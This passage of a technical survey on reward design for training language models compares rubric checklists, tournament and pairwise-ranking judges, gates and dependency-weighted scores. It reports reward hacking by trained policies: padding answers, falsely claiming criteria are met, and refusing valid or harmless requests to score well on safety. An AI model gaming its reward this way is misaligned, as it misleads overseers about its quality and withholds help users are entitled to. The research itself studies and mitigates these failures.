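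Some researchers therefore revise the criteria as the policy changes. Shan and Shao (2026) describe one such system, EvoLM, in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. EvoLM favours criteria that help a fixed judge separate better answers from worse ones. One criterion began as a general requirement for mathematical accuracy and became a statement that the answer is 144. The checklist then contains an answer key, so training depends on whether 144 is correct.

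Good criteria cannot make up for a judge that cannot apply them. Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on their yes-or-no statements. The smallest was right 43.8 per cent of the time, worse than chance, and the others scored 68.1, 74.8 and 93.6 per cent. Policies trained with the weaker graders refused more harmless requests. In Gunjal and colleagues' tests, checklists helped the weakest judge most. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the trained policy scored 26.7 per cent with checklists and 22.0 without, but with a 14-billion-parameter judge the figures were 25.0 and 24.9. The benefit depends on more than the judge's size.

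Policies can also exploit the wording of criteria. Shan and Shao list padding an answer to make it look complete, refusing valid requests to score well on safety, and claiming to have met a criterion without doing the work. Padding is the easiest of these to look for, because length is simple to measure. Nagar and colleagues' best model wrote about 8,300 characters per answer, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5, and its largest lead was on completeness, at 80.9 to 59.6 per cent. They attribute the length to thorough coverage of clinical steps. A checklist made mostly of positive criteria would produce long answers whether or not the extra text was useful, because each added point may raise the score and superfluous text loses no marks unless a criterion penalises it.

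## Ranking a model's own answers during training, 2025 to 2026

A reward model trained once on stored comparisons becomes less reliable as the policy begins to write answers unlike those in the comparisons. In 2025 researchers began to replace it with a judge model that compares the policy's new answers with each other at every training step. This keeps the comparisons up to date, although the judge can still be wrong. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two early versions. Pref-GRPO, a method for training image generators, compared every pair of sampled images. Writing-Zero compared each text with a randomly chosen reference and recorded only whether it was better or worse.

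### From wins to rewards

The simplest reward is the share of its comparisons that an answer wins. For a group of $G$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$,

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}[\,y_i \succ y_j\,]$$

GRPO then turns these win rates into advantages in the usual way. Suppose readers who cannot check the arithmetic judge the four answers to the train question. They rank the clear explanation of the wrong time above the terse explanation of the right time, so the order is A, C, B, D.

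| Answer | Win rate | Advantage | Advantage if the judge checks the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right, clear) | 1 | +1.34 | +1.34 |
| B (right, terse) | 1/3 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| C (wrong, clear) | 2/3 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| D (wrong, terse) | 0 | −1.34 | −1.34 |

Training makes C more probable and B less probable, as it did with the weighted checklist. This happens because the readers cannot do the sum, not because of the choice of weights, as with the checklist. More comparisons by the same readers would not help, because they would make the same mistake each time.

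A ranking of four answers without ties always produces these four advantages, whether the answers are nearly identical or very different. Zhang and colleagues see this as a benefit. They had a judge model score each answer in a group separately, several times, and found that an answer's score varied between repeats about as much as scores varied within the group. As a policy improves, its answers become more alike and their scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. GRPO then magnifies the judge's noise when it divides by the standard deviation. Ranking keeps the rewards spread out but does not remove the noise, because in a group of four, an arbitrary choice between two equally good answers still separates their advantages by at least 0.89.

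### The cost of comparing every pair

Scoring $G$ answers takes $G$ judgements, while comparing every pair takes $G(G-1)/2$. Judge models also have position bias, a tendency to favour the answer in a particular place, such as the first. A developer can cancel a constant bias by showing each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgements.

| Answers in the group | Separate scores | Comparisons, one order | Comparisons, both orders |
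|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |

Zhang and colleagues show their judge each pair of answers in both orders. The judge scores each answer, and they add each answer's two scores before choosing a winner. Showing each pair once in a random order takes less compute. This prevents the bias from favouring any answer on average, but a judge that picks the first answer whenever two are close will decide close pairs at random.

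### Tournaments

In January 2026 Zhang and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, compared five tournament designs that need different numbers of matches. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to plan journeys with tools such as map and timetable searches. Qwen3-Max judged each match by reading both plans and the reasoning and tool calls behind them. The researchers converted the final places into evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for first place to 0 for last.

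The last column of the table shows the percentage of test comparisons in which the trained policy beat reference plans from a stronger commercial model. Before reinforcement learning, the policy won 16.4 per cent.

| Design | Procedure | Matches for 8 answers | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | every answer meets every other | 28 | 32.9% |
| Seeded single elimination | matches against an anchor set the seeds for a knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
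| Double elimination | random draw, and two defeats eliminate an answer | 14 | 30.2% |
| Swiss system | each round pairs answers with the same record | 12 | 28.3% |
| Anchor only | every answer meets the anchor | 7 | 27.8% |

The anchor is an answer the policy generates by always choosing the most probable next token. The other seven answers each get a rough score from being compared with the anchor, but two answers that both beat it are never compared with each other, so their order is uncertain.

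A knockout provides those meetings, but its results depend on the draw. If eight answers are drawn at random, the second-best has a 3 in 7 chance of meeting the best before the final, and if they do meet, it finishes third or lower even if the judge makes no mistakes. Seeding the answers by their preliminary matches against the anchor keeps the strongest apart until late in the tournament. Average scores from earlier matches determine the order of answers eliminated in the same round.

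Seeded elimination came within half a point of the round robin using half as many matches. But the test had only 250 questions, so each win rate has a standard error of roughly three percentage points. The results do not clearly separate the top three designs, although all five improved on the starting model.

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used seeded elimination with 16 plans per group, which takes 30 matches instead of 120. The policy's win rate rose to 41.8 per cent, while GRPO with separate scores stayed at 16.4 per cent. On a second task, the policy completed 99 per cent of its research reports, compared with 17 per cent for GRPO. However, the judge in the GRPO runs read only the final answers, so these comparisons changed both the form of judgement and the information the judge had. Qwen3-Max was also one of the two models that evaluated the results, and these evaluators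 agreed with people 73.9 per cent of the time.

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) uses a simpler design. It shuffles the answers, pairs them, and gives the winner of each match one point and a place in the next round. It repeats the whole knockout with new draws, adds up each answer's points, and rescales the totals from 0 to 1. One knockout among eight answers takes seven comparisons, so four knockouts take 28, the same number as comparing every pair once.

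The points do not approach the win rates even after many repeats, because a strong answer plays more matches than a weak one. If a judge always ranks the four train answers correctly, A wins both its matches and gets 2 points every time. B gets 1 point unless the draw pairs it with A, which happens a third of the time, so it averages 2/3. C averages 1/3 and D gets nothing. The advantages are then +1.65, −0.11, −0.55 and −0.99. This reward makes B, the second-best answer, slightly less probable, whereas the win rate made it more probable. A knockout concentrates the reward on the winner, which suits a developer who wants the policy to copy only its best answers.

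Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research reports using web search, sampling eight reports per question. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored the reports against a checklist for each question, both during training and for the first two score columns below. The scores in the last column come from a different Qwen model that was not used in training.

| Reward | Comparisons per question | Training time | Score after one pass through the data | Score after two passes | New judge's score after one pass |
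|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five methods with separate scores | – | – | 42.8 | 50.7 | 33.5 |
| Every pair | 28 | 88.6 h | 46.3 | 50.6 | 35.5 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 h | 42.4 | 50.2 | 38.6 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 h | 51.0 | 53.0 | 42.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 h | 52.3 | 47.8 | 38.7 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 h | 46.3 | 55.0 | 43.1 |

Every knockout run scored higher than every other method with the new judge, so the gains did not come only from fitting the training judge's preferences. Among the four knockout runs, the one with three knockouts scored best after one pass and worst after two, while the one with four knockouts came third after one pass and first after two. Each row comes from a single training run, and the scores vary too irregularly to show how many knockouts are best. Yang and colleagues also marked the same trained policies three times and found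 very small differences, which shows that the marking was consistent but not how much results would vary between training runs. The advantage was smaller on a test of medical conversations, where two knockouts scored 52.5, comparing every pair scored 51.7, and the best method that scored answers separately reached 50.6.

The number of comparisons did not predict training time well. One knockout tournament required seven judgements per question and took almost 60 hours, while the methods that scored each answer separately took 11.5 hours on average. A judge can score all eight answers at once, but each round of a knockout can't start until the previous round has finished.

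### Judges that reason before they choose

The judges in these tournaments were general language models following a prompt. Developers can also train a model specifically to judge. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on 40,500 comparisons in which annotators had explained their choices. The models learned by imitation to write such an explanation and then the letter of the better answer.

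Explanations from people are expensive, and reinforcement learning can train a judge without them. In 2025 Guo, Chi and colleagues trained Reward Reasoning Models on stored comparisons. The judge reads a question and two answers, reasons about them and picks one. Its reward is +1 if the choice matches the stored label and −1 if it does not. A judge that guesses at random still earns +1 half the time.

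Dual-weighted reinforcement learning, a 2025 method, builds on the Bradley–Terry loss. The judge model writes several chains of reasoning about a pair of answers, each leading to a probability that the labeller's choice is better. One weight focuses training on pairs where the judge still disagrees with the labeller. The other gives more credit to chains that lead to higher probabilities. A chain that leads to a probability of 0.9 therefore earns more credit than one that leads to 0.6, whereas a right-or-wrong reward would treat both as correct.

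Wang and colleagues found that their reasoning judges picked the better answer much more often than ordinary reward models trained on the same comparisons. But when they used the probability of the judge's chosen letter as the reward, the trained policies were only slightly better. Once a judge has written its reasoning, this probability is usually close to 0 or 1, so two good answers can both score 0.99 and the reward barely distinguishes them. In a related test with a judge that rated single answers, 88 per cent of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

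### Contradictory verdicts

In August 2026 Wang and colleagues proposed ranking-based reward construction (RRC), which uses the judge only to choose the winner of every pair in a group of eight answers, then counts each answer's wins. Because the judge's reasoning varies between attempts, they can have it compare each pair eight times and take the majority verdict.

Majority verdicts can still contradict each other. Suppose the judge prefers A to B by 7 votes to 1, B to C by 6 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 3. Each answer then has one win, and all three get the same reward. Wang and colleagues resolve such cycles with the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that overrules the fewest votes:

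| Ranking | Votes overruled |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 |
| C, A, B | 3 + 1 + 6 = 10 |
| B, C, A | 7 + 2 + 3 = 12 |

The other three possible rankings overrule between 12 and 16 votes, so the rule gives the ranking A, B, C, and the win counts become 2, 1 and 0. Eight answers have 40,320 possible rankings, so Wang and colleagues use a shortcut. They fix the order of one pair at a time, starting with the most lopsided vote, and skip any verdict that would create a cycle. In the three-answer example, they would accept A over B and B over C, which already puts A above C.

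The repair treats the contradiction as a mistake. But if the three answers are equally good, the original tie was correct, and the repaired ranking turns chance differences in the votes into rewards. In the experiments, the repair raised AlpacaEval scores by 0.6 percentage points with the smaller judge and 1.9 with the larger one.

Wang and colleagues also tried counting how many of eight anchor answers each answer beat. A fixed reference model had written the anchors in advance. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and GPT-5 judged its answers for AlpacaEval. The table shows the results with the larger judge.

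| Reward | Training time | AlpacaEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model | 8.2 h | 33.2% | 42.0% |
| Probability of the judge's choice | 10.5 h | 35.8% | 41.2% |
| Wins against the group | 13.2 h | 38.7% | 46.4% |
| Wins against the group, eight votes | 15.2 h | 40.0% | 47.4% |
| Wins against anchors | 10.6 h | 39.4% | 47.8% |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 11.8 h | 41.3% | 48.6% |

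Extra computing alone does not explain the improvement. With the smaller judge, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many judgements as the ranking methods and averaged the results. The probability method scored 30.1 per cent on AlpacaEval, compared with 36.4 for wins against the group and 35.8 for wins against anchors.

They present anchors as the method that needs less computation, but comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons, while comparing the answers with each other takes 28. For eight answers, anchors reduce the number of comparisons only if there are three or fewer anchors. Training nevertheless took less time with anchors. Preparing the anchors in advance cannot explain this, because comparing the answers with each other requires no anchors.

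### Reusing earlier answers

All these methods discard most of what the judge has found out once a training step is over. *RankBuffer* (2026), published in September, describes a way to keep some of it. For each training question, it stores a few earlier answers in order from worst to best. The starting set consists of four answers from Nectar, a public collection of ranked answers. One step then works as follows:

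1. The judge reads the stored answers and places each new one between two of them, or at either end. It can place all eight at the same time.
2. If several new answers land in the same gap, the judge ranks them against each other in a single call.
3. The combined order gives evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1.
4. The program updates the stored set. It adds new answers that fall beyond either end, adds one from the middle of any crowded gap, and removes stored answers that have had no new neighbours for three passes through the data.

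The first stage takes eight calls for eight answers and the second takes at most four. In the experiments, the total averaged about nine calls. *RankBuffer* compares the method with the earlier ones, using the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy and 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge for each. The average score covers four tests of open-ended requests and writing.

| Reward | Judge calls | Text processed by the judge (million tokens) | Average score |
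|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores (GRPO) | 31,374 | 25.0 | 53.1 |
| Tournament-GRPO, three knockouts | 84,000 | 157.3 | 56.8 |
| ArenaRL | 101,388 | 154.9 | 57.5 |
| RRC, wins against the group | 104,028 | 200.8 | 57.7 |
| RankBuffer | 36,861 | 88.8 | 57.3 |

The four ranking methods finished within one point of each other, so without error estimates their order means little. RankBuffer's advantage is that it used less than half as many tokens as RRC. It still used 3.5 times as many as separate scores, because the judge rereads the stored answers every time it places a new one. ArenaRL led GRPO by about four points in the table, far less than the 25 points in Zhang and colleagues' travel experiment. The tasks differ, but here the two methods also used the same judge on the same kind of text. The judge also marked the final tests, so some of the improvement in every row may reflect its preferences.

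Both stages of the ranking contributed to the scores. When new answers in the same gap shared a rank, the average score fell to 54.3. When the judge received only labels for the stored answers and not their text, the AlpacaEval score fell from 82.8 to 51.9 per cent. The evidence for updating the stored set is mixed. Freezing the set after the first pass lowered the average from 57.3 to 55.0 when the starting answers came from Nectar, but raised it from 55.3 to 56.5 when they came from the policy itself.

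### The best answer in a bad group

A ranking puts one answer first even when all of them are wrong. If all four answers to the train question give the wrong time, scoring them against an answer key gives each one zero, and the policy does not change. Ranking them still produces win rates from 1 to 0, so the top-ranked wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.34. For the same reason, the worst of four excellent answers gets −1.34. The average win rate is 0.5 in every group, so a chart of rewards cannot show whether the policy is improving. Yang and colleagues therefore judged progress only by separate tests.

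Reinforcing the best answer in a bad group can help when the answers differ in ways that matter. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on travel searches without first showing it any demonstrations. It won none of its test comparisons at the start and 71 per cent after 160 steps. A reward given only for complete success would have given this model little to learn from at first. In the train question, however, all four answers gave the wrong time, and the most charming one was no closer to the correct time of 17:15.

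A fixed outside standard can separate the two situations. In RRC's anchor method, an answer that beats no anchor gets no reward. If the anchors are eight good explanations that give 17:15, and the judge checks the sum, four wrong answers all get zero and training doesn't change the policy. Cai and colleagues' critic has a similar effect, because an answer gets no reward if the critic correctly picks the expert's answer over it. In GRPO, however, a single mistake by the judge can undo this protection. If the judge lets one wrong answer beat one anchor, the win counts are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and that answer gets an advantage of +1.73. The anchors must also be good. Wang and colleagues took theirs from a reference model without selecting for quality, so on a question that model cannot answer, a bad answer may beat all eight.

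Other anchors set no minimum standard. ArenaRL takes its anchor from the current policy, so the anchor is bad whenever the policy is. RankBuffer's reward depends only on how the eight new answers rank against each other. If the judge places all eight below the worst stored answer, which would be a clear sign that something is wrong, the best of them still earns 1, and the worst joins the stored set as its new lowest answer.

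Fixed anchors also become less useful as the policy improves, because once every answer beats every anchor, the rewards are equal again. This may be why RRC's anchor method did badly in *RankBuffer*'s tests, averaging 51.6 with the same seven Nectar answers as anchors throughout. In RankBuffer's own stored sets, policy answers that had ranked above every earlier answer made up 82 per cent of the top tenth of the scale by the end of training. Adding them keeps the top of the scale useful, but new answers there are then compared mostly with the policy's own earlier answers, ranked by the same judge.

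## Essential criteria and gates in place of weighted sums, 2026

A ranking can reward the best of several bad answers because it sets no minimum standard. A weighted checklist contains standards, but it adds up the verdicts, so an answer can fail the most important standard and still score well, as answer C did in the train example despite giving the wrong time. In 2026 several groups of researchers measured how much this harms training and proposed other ways of combining the verdicts.

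Compensation also affects what a policy learns first, because meeting a criterion adds its full weight to the reward, however difficult that is. For any criterion worth 2 points out of 7, raising the chance of meeting it by ten percentage points adds 0.029 to the expected reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care and a reminder to drink water. With equal weights, both add the same amount to the reward, but the reminder is much easier to learn.

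### Judge errors and incomplete checklists

A rising checklist score can mislead because the judge may credit criteria that the answer does not meet, or because the checklist may omit something important even when the judge is right. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these two problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions, each with its own checklist. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini judged one training run and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B judged another.

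A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same criteria, but only for evaluation. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | New credit rejected, medical | New credit rejected, science |
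|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, about two thirds of the credit the policy had newly learned to earn was for criteria it had not met. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, even though the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

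Across the four runs, the judges wrongly gave credit 53,447 times. In 36 per cent of these cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In 35 per cent, it gave credit for something the answer had left unstated, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related idea in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions.

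Few developers can afford to run three large models to check every criterion, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper warning sign. They put the checklist in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how far the policy's probability for those answers falls when the checklist is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the checklist. Within each run, it closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. In both runs with GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped shrinking partway through, within 100 steps of the panel's peak score.

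The second problem appeared even with the better judge. The panel compared the final medical policy's answers with those of the model before training. With the checklists, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of questions, but without them it preferred the earlier model on 78.4 per cent. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

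One likely reason is that the checklists mostly list things to include. In 500 checklists, these inclusion criteria carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or that ruled something out carried 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of verification and exclusion criteria met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and they trained only one policy in each setting.

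### Isolating the weighted sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September, tests whether the weighted sum itself is at fault. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and gave each medical policy two scores. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for individual questions, which resemble the training checklists. Appropriateness is the score on other HealthBench criteria that clinicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. One of these criteria is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

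In the smaller model, training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, averaged over three runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not the judge used in training, produced both scores. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that case. In comparisons of medical answers without a checklist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer 66 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6-luna chose it 94 per cent of the time.

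The fault was visible before any training, when the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy could therefore omit the key advice, mention a term and still increase its reward. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised the reward by 0.3 points, because no criterion forbade the test.

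Other explanations did not account for the drop in appropriateness. Halving the length limit made answers 42 per cent shorter, but appropriateness was still only 27.1. With different weights, it was 25.3. A strong KL penalty restored appropriateness only by keeping the policy so close to the untrained model that it learned little. A model that imitated answers from the same collection of checklists and answers reached 66.3, so the medical questions were not the cause.

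The effect of the weighted sum varied between subjects. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The paper does not explain the improvement.

### A gate on the essential criteria

The simplest repair is to require an answer to meet the essential criteria before the rest count. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, apply such a gate to questions about images. They label each criterion essential or additional and give each answer a score $s_k$ between 0 and 1 on every criterion. The reward is

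$$r = m \sum_k w_k\, s_k$$

where $m$ is either 0 or 1. It is 0 if the answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it meets two or more essential criteria only partly, with scores from 0.5 up to but not including 1. A second gate sets the reward to zero for faults such as endless repetition.

For the train question, the developer would make the right time essential and keep the weights of 3, 2 and 2:

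| Answer | Passes the gate | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right, clear) | yes | 1 | +1.57 |
| B (right, terse) | yes | 0.43 | +0.17 |
| C (wrong, clear) | no | 0 | −0.87 |
| D (wrong, terse) | no | 0 | −0.87 |

Training now makes B more probable and C less probable, whereas the plain weighted sum did the opposite. The clipped penalty in Nagar and colleagues' formula gave the same four rewards as the gate, but only because its 4 points cancelled the 4 points C earned on other criteria. If the developer added another style criterion, C could score above zero again under that formula, but with the gate a wrong answer can't gain from any number of added criteria.

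A gate is a short decision tree. Its root tests whether the time is correct. The "no" branch leads to a leaf with a reward of 0, and the "yes" branch leads to a leaf with the weighted sum. A developer chooses the test, whereas a program chose the tests in the trees grown from comparisons. Because one leaf holds a formula instead of a fixed number, even a tree with two leaves can give many different rewards. Yu and colleagues' rule adds a second test, which checks whether the answer only partly meets two or more essential criteria.

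They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, which accepts images, on three sets of questions and tested it on 15 benchmarks. It averaged 73.5 before this training.

| Training questions | Answer key alone | Checklist with a gate |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The checklist did better each time, but these runs do not show how much the gate contributed, because Yu and colleagues also added criteria for intermediate steps, rescaled the scores and trained a special judge. For each policy, they reported the saved version with the best average on these same benchmarks, which probably makes all six trained scores somewhat too high.

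### What a gate costs

If every answer in a group fails the gate, every reward is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question. This happens often when the essential criterion is difficult. If a policy passes the gate 5 per cent of the time, all eight sampled answers will fail in 66 per cent of groups. Partial credit would have given the policy some information about the differences between those answers, but in the train example it taught the policy to write like C.

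Yu and colleagues' rescaling softens this where a criterion has a finely graded score, such as how closely the answer's text matches a target. It stretches the scores within each group to make small differences count. If every answer falls below the pass threshold, the best one gets 0.5, which counts as partly met, so it can pass the gate if it fully meets the other essential criteria. If the answers are all equally wrong, they all still get zero. But an answer that matches two essential targets by 90 per cent gets 0.5 on both if the other answers match them better, and the gate then removes its whole reward.

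A single mistaken verdict also does more harm under a gate. Suppose the judge wrongly decides that A's time is incorrect. With the gate, A's reward falls from 1 to 0 and its advantage becomes −0.58, so training discourages the best answer. With the weighted sum, A would keep a reward of 0.57 and have an advantage of +0.76. If the judge makes the opposite mistake and accepts C's wrong time, C gets the full reward of 1 under either rule. Shan and Shao also describe gates as brittle and note that systems that revise their own checklists tend to simplify them.

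It therefore makes sense to check the gate with a program wherever possible. In Yu and colleagues' system, a language model finds the relevant value in the answer without being given the correct one, and a program compares the two. In a test on answers written to fool the judge, the false-positive rate for those that discussed the problem but never gave a final answer was 11.5 per cent, compared with 15.1 per cent without the program. The program cannot prevent the language model from returning a value that the answer never stated. On ordinary answers, the judge scored 95.0 per cent of criteria correctly, but got every criterion right for only 87.3 per cent of answers. A gate that depends on several essential criteria will therefore go wrong more often than one that depends on a single criterion.

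### Criteria that must hold together

The method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, called ProRubric, does not single out one essential criterion. Before training, a language model sorts each checklist into two to five bundles. For an urgent medical case, these might cover ruling out dangerous conditions, choosing tests, and deciding where the patient should go next. An answer earns a bundle's weight only if it meets every criterion in it. If $W_k$ is the total weight of bundle $k$ and $c_i$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $i$, the reward is

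$$r = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} c_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

If a bundle's criteria are independent, the value of improving one is proportional to the chance that the answer meets all the others. In a bundle of three, if the policy meets each of the other two half the time, meeting the third adds a quarter of the bundle's weight on average. If it meets each of them 90 per cent of the time, meeting the third adds 81 per cent. A policy can therefore no longer gain much by meeting only the easiest criterion in each bundle.

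The language model also rewrites each bundle as one description ending in a failure clause, which names something that voids the whole bundle, such as delaying urgent care. The judge reads this description and gives one verdict. In the edited clinical answers, bundling the criteria in their original wording alone turned the gain of 0.3 points for an unnecessary high-risk test into a loss of 1.4 points. With ProRubric's rewritten descriptions and failure clauses, the loss was 5.8 points.

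The table compares medical policies trained from the 4-billion-parameter model. The two rows marked "original wording" changed only how the verdicts were combined.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Bundles, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating, original wording | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
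| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each bundle | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single bundle | 36.9 | 33.5 |

All the alternatives recovered between 8 and 11 of the 28 points lost with the weighted sum. This is good evidence against scoring each criterion alone and adding the results, but it doesn't show that criteria must be met together, because partial credit and a single overall rating of the unchanged checklist worked almost as well. Gunjal and colleagues had also obtained their best results with an overall rating. In science, regrouping or rating the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the wording of the criteria mattered there as well.

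None of these policies regained the untrained model's appropriateness. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training, because the bundle scores are added together and the policy can still gain by writing more to satisfy another bundle. Putting every criterion in a single bundle removes this incentive, but an answer must then meet the entire checklist to earn any reward. In about two thirds of the sampled groups in that run, all the answers received the same reward.

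Bundling can also rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose the train checklist puts the right time and the steps in one bundle worth 5, and suitability for a child in another worth 2. Answer B gives the right time without the steps, so it scores 0. Answer C scores 2/7, or 0.29, for its clear prose and again ranks above B. The bundle makes the steps as necessary as the right time, which the developer did not intend.

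### GEAR and partial dependence

Criteria can also depend on one another to different degrees. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example that an answer should not earn full credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. Penalties can depend on context too. For example, an answer should lose points for omitting a medical warning only if it gives medical advice. They call it false credit propagation when a reward ignores such conditions.

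Their method, GEAR, represents these conditions as links in a graph, which a language model draws once for each checklist. Each link has a retention factor $\lambda$, the share of a criterion's credit that remains if its condition is not met. The factor is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion does not apply at all without the condition. If the judge gives criterion $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being met, its adjusted probability is

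$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(q_j + (1 - q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where the product covers every condition $j$ linked to criterion $i$. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted probabilities, divided by the total positive weight.

In the train example, the right time could be a strong prerequisite for the other two criteria. Answer C then keeps a fifth of its credit and scores (0 + 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2)/7 = 0.11, below B's 0.43. The advantages are +1.58, +0.11, −0.70 and −0.99, so training still distinguishes C from D. The rule can also account for an uncertain judge. If the judge gives A's time a 0.6 probability of being right, A's other two criteria keep 68 per cent of their credit and A scores 0.65, whereas a hard gate would have to pass or fail A. Setting every $\lambda$ to 1 gives the ordinary weighted sum, and setting every $\lambda$ to 0 with yes-or-no verdicts gives hard gates.

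Lv and colleagues trained two models with each of the three rules, using the same questions, criteria and judge. They averaged the scores over three training runs and three tests, which covered medicine, writing and law.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than the weighted sum they were meant to improve on. The HealthBench checklists averaged 11.5 criteria and 10.9 links, so a mistake on almost any criterion could cancel credit for others. In 300 human-labelled cases, hard gates kept only 23 per cent of the credit an answer deserved, while GEAR kept 65 per cent and still removed most of the undeserved credit. The experiment did not test using only one gate, checked by an accurate program, which would have far fewer chances to go wrong.

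GEAR's gain depends on using the right links. With the Qwen model on HealthBench, GEAR scored 62.9 with its own links and 55.8 with random ones, while the weighted sum scored 56.7. People who checked 180 links judged 91.7 per cent of them valid, though this check could not detect missing links. Lv and colleagues also tried writing the conditions into the criteria and using an ordinary weighted sum. Averaged over both models, this scored 70.2, compared with 66.5 for the original criteria and 73.3 for GEAR, so clearer wording achieved more than half of the gain without a graph.

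These tests mostly score answers against criteria, and the September experiments showed that such scores can rise as answers get worse. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's answer to the weighted sum's in 72.9 per cent of the pairs that were not ties. However, they judged how well the answers fitted the checklist, not whether an expert would consider them correct, and they did not compare GEAR with the untrained model.

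### Inferring quality from the pattern of verdicts

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing. In an examination, a correct answer to a hard question says more about a strong student than a correct answer to an easy one. Their Rubric Response Theory treats each criterion as an exam question with a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$. An answer of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ with probability

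$$P(\text{met}) = \Phi\big(a_j (z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve, the cumulative normal distribution. When quality equals difficulty, the probability is one half. Discrimination sets how steeply the probability rises with quality. For a criterion with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, an answer of quality 1 is about 5 times as likely to meet it as an answer of quality −1. With a discrimination of 2, it is 43 times as likely, so meeting the criterion is much stronger evidence of a good answer.

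A small network predicts both parameters from the question and the text of the criterion, and the program updates it with new verdicts as the policy changes. The reward for an answer is the value of $z$ that best explains all its verdicts, given a prior assumption that quality follows a bell curve centred on zero. Two answers with the same number of points can therefore get different rewards, which gives GRPO more to learn from in groups where a weighted sum would produce ties.

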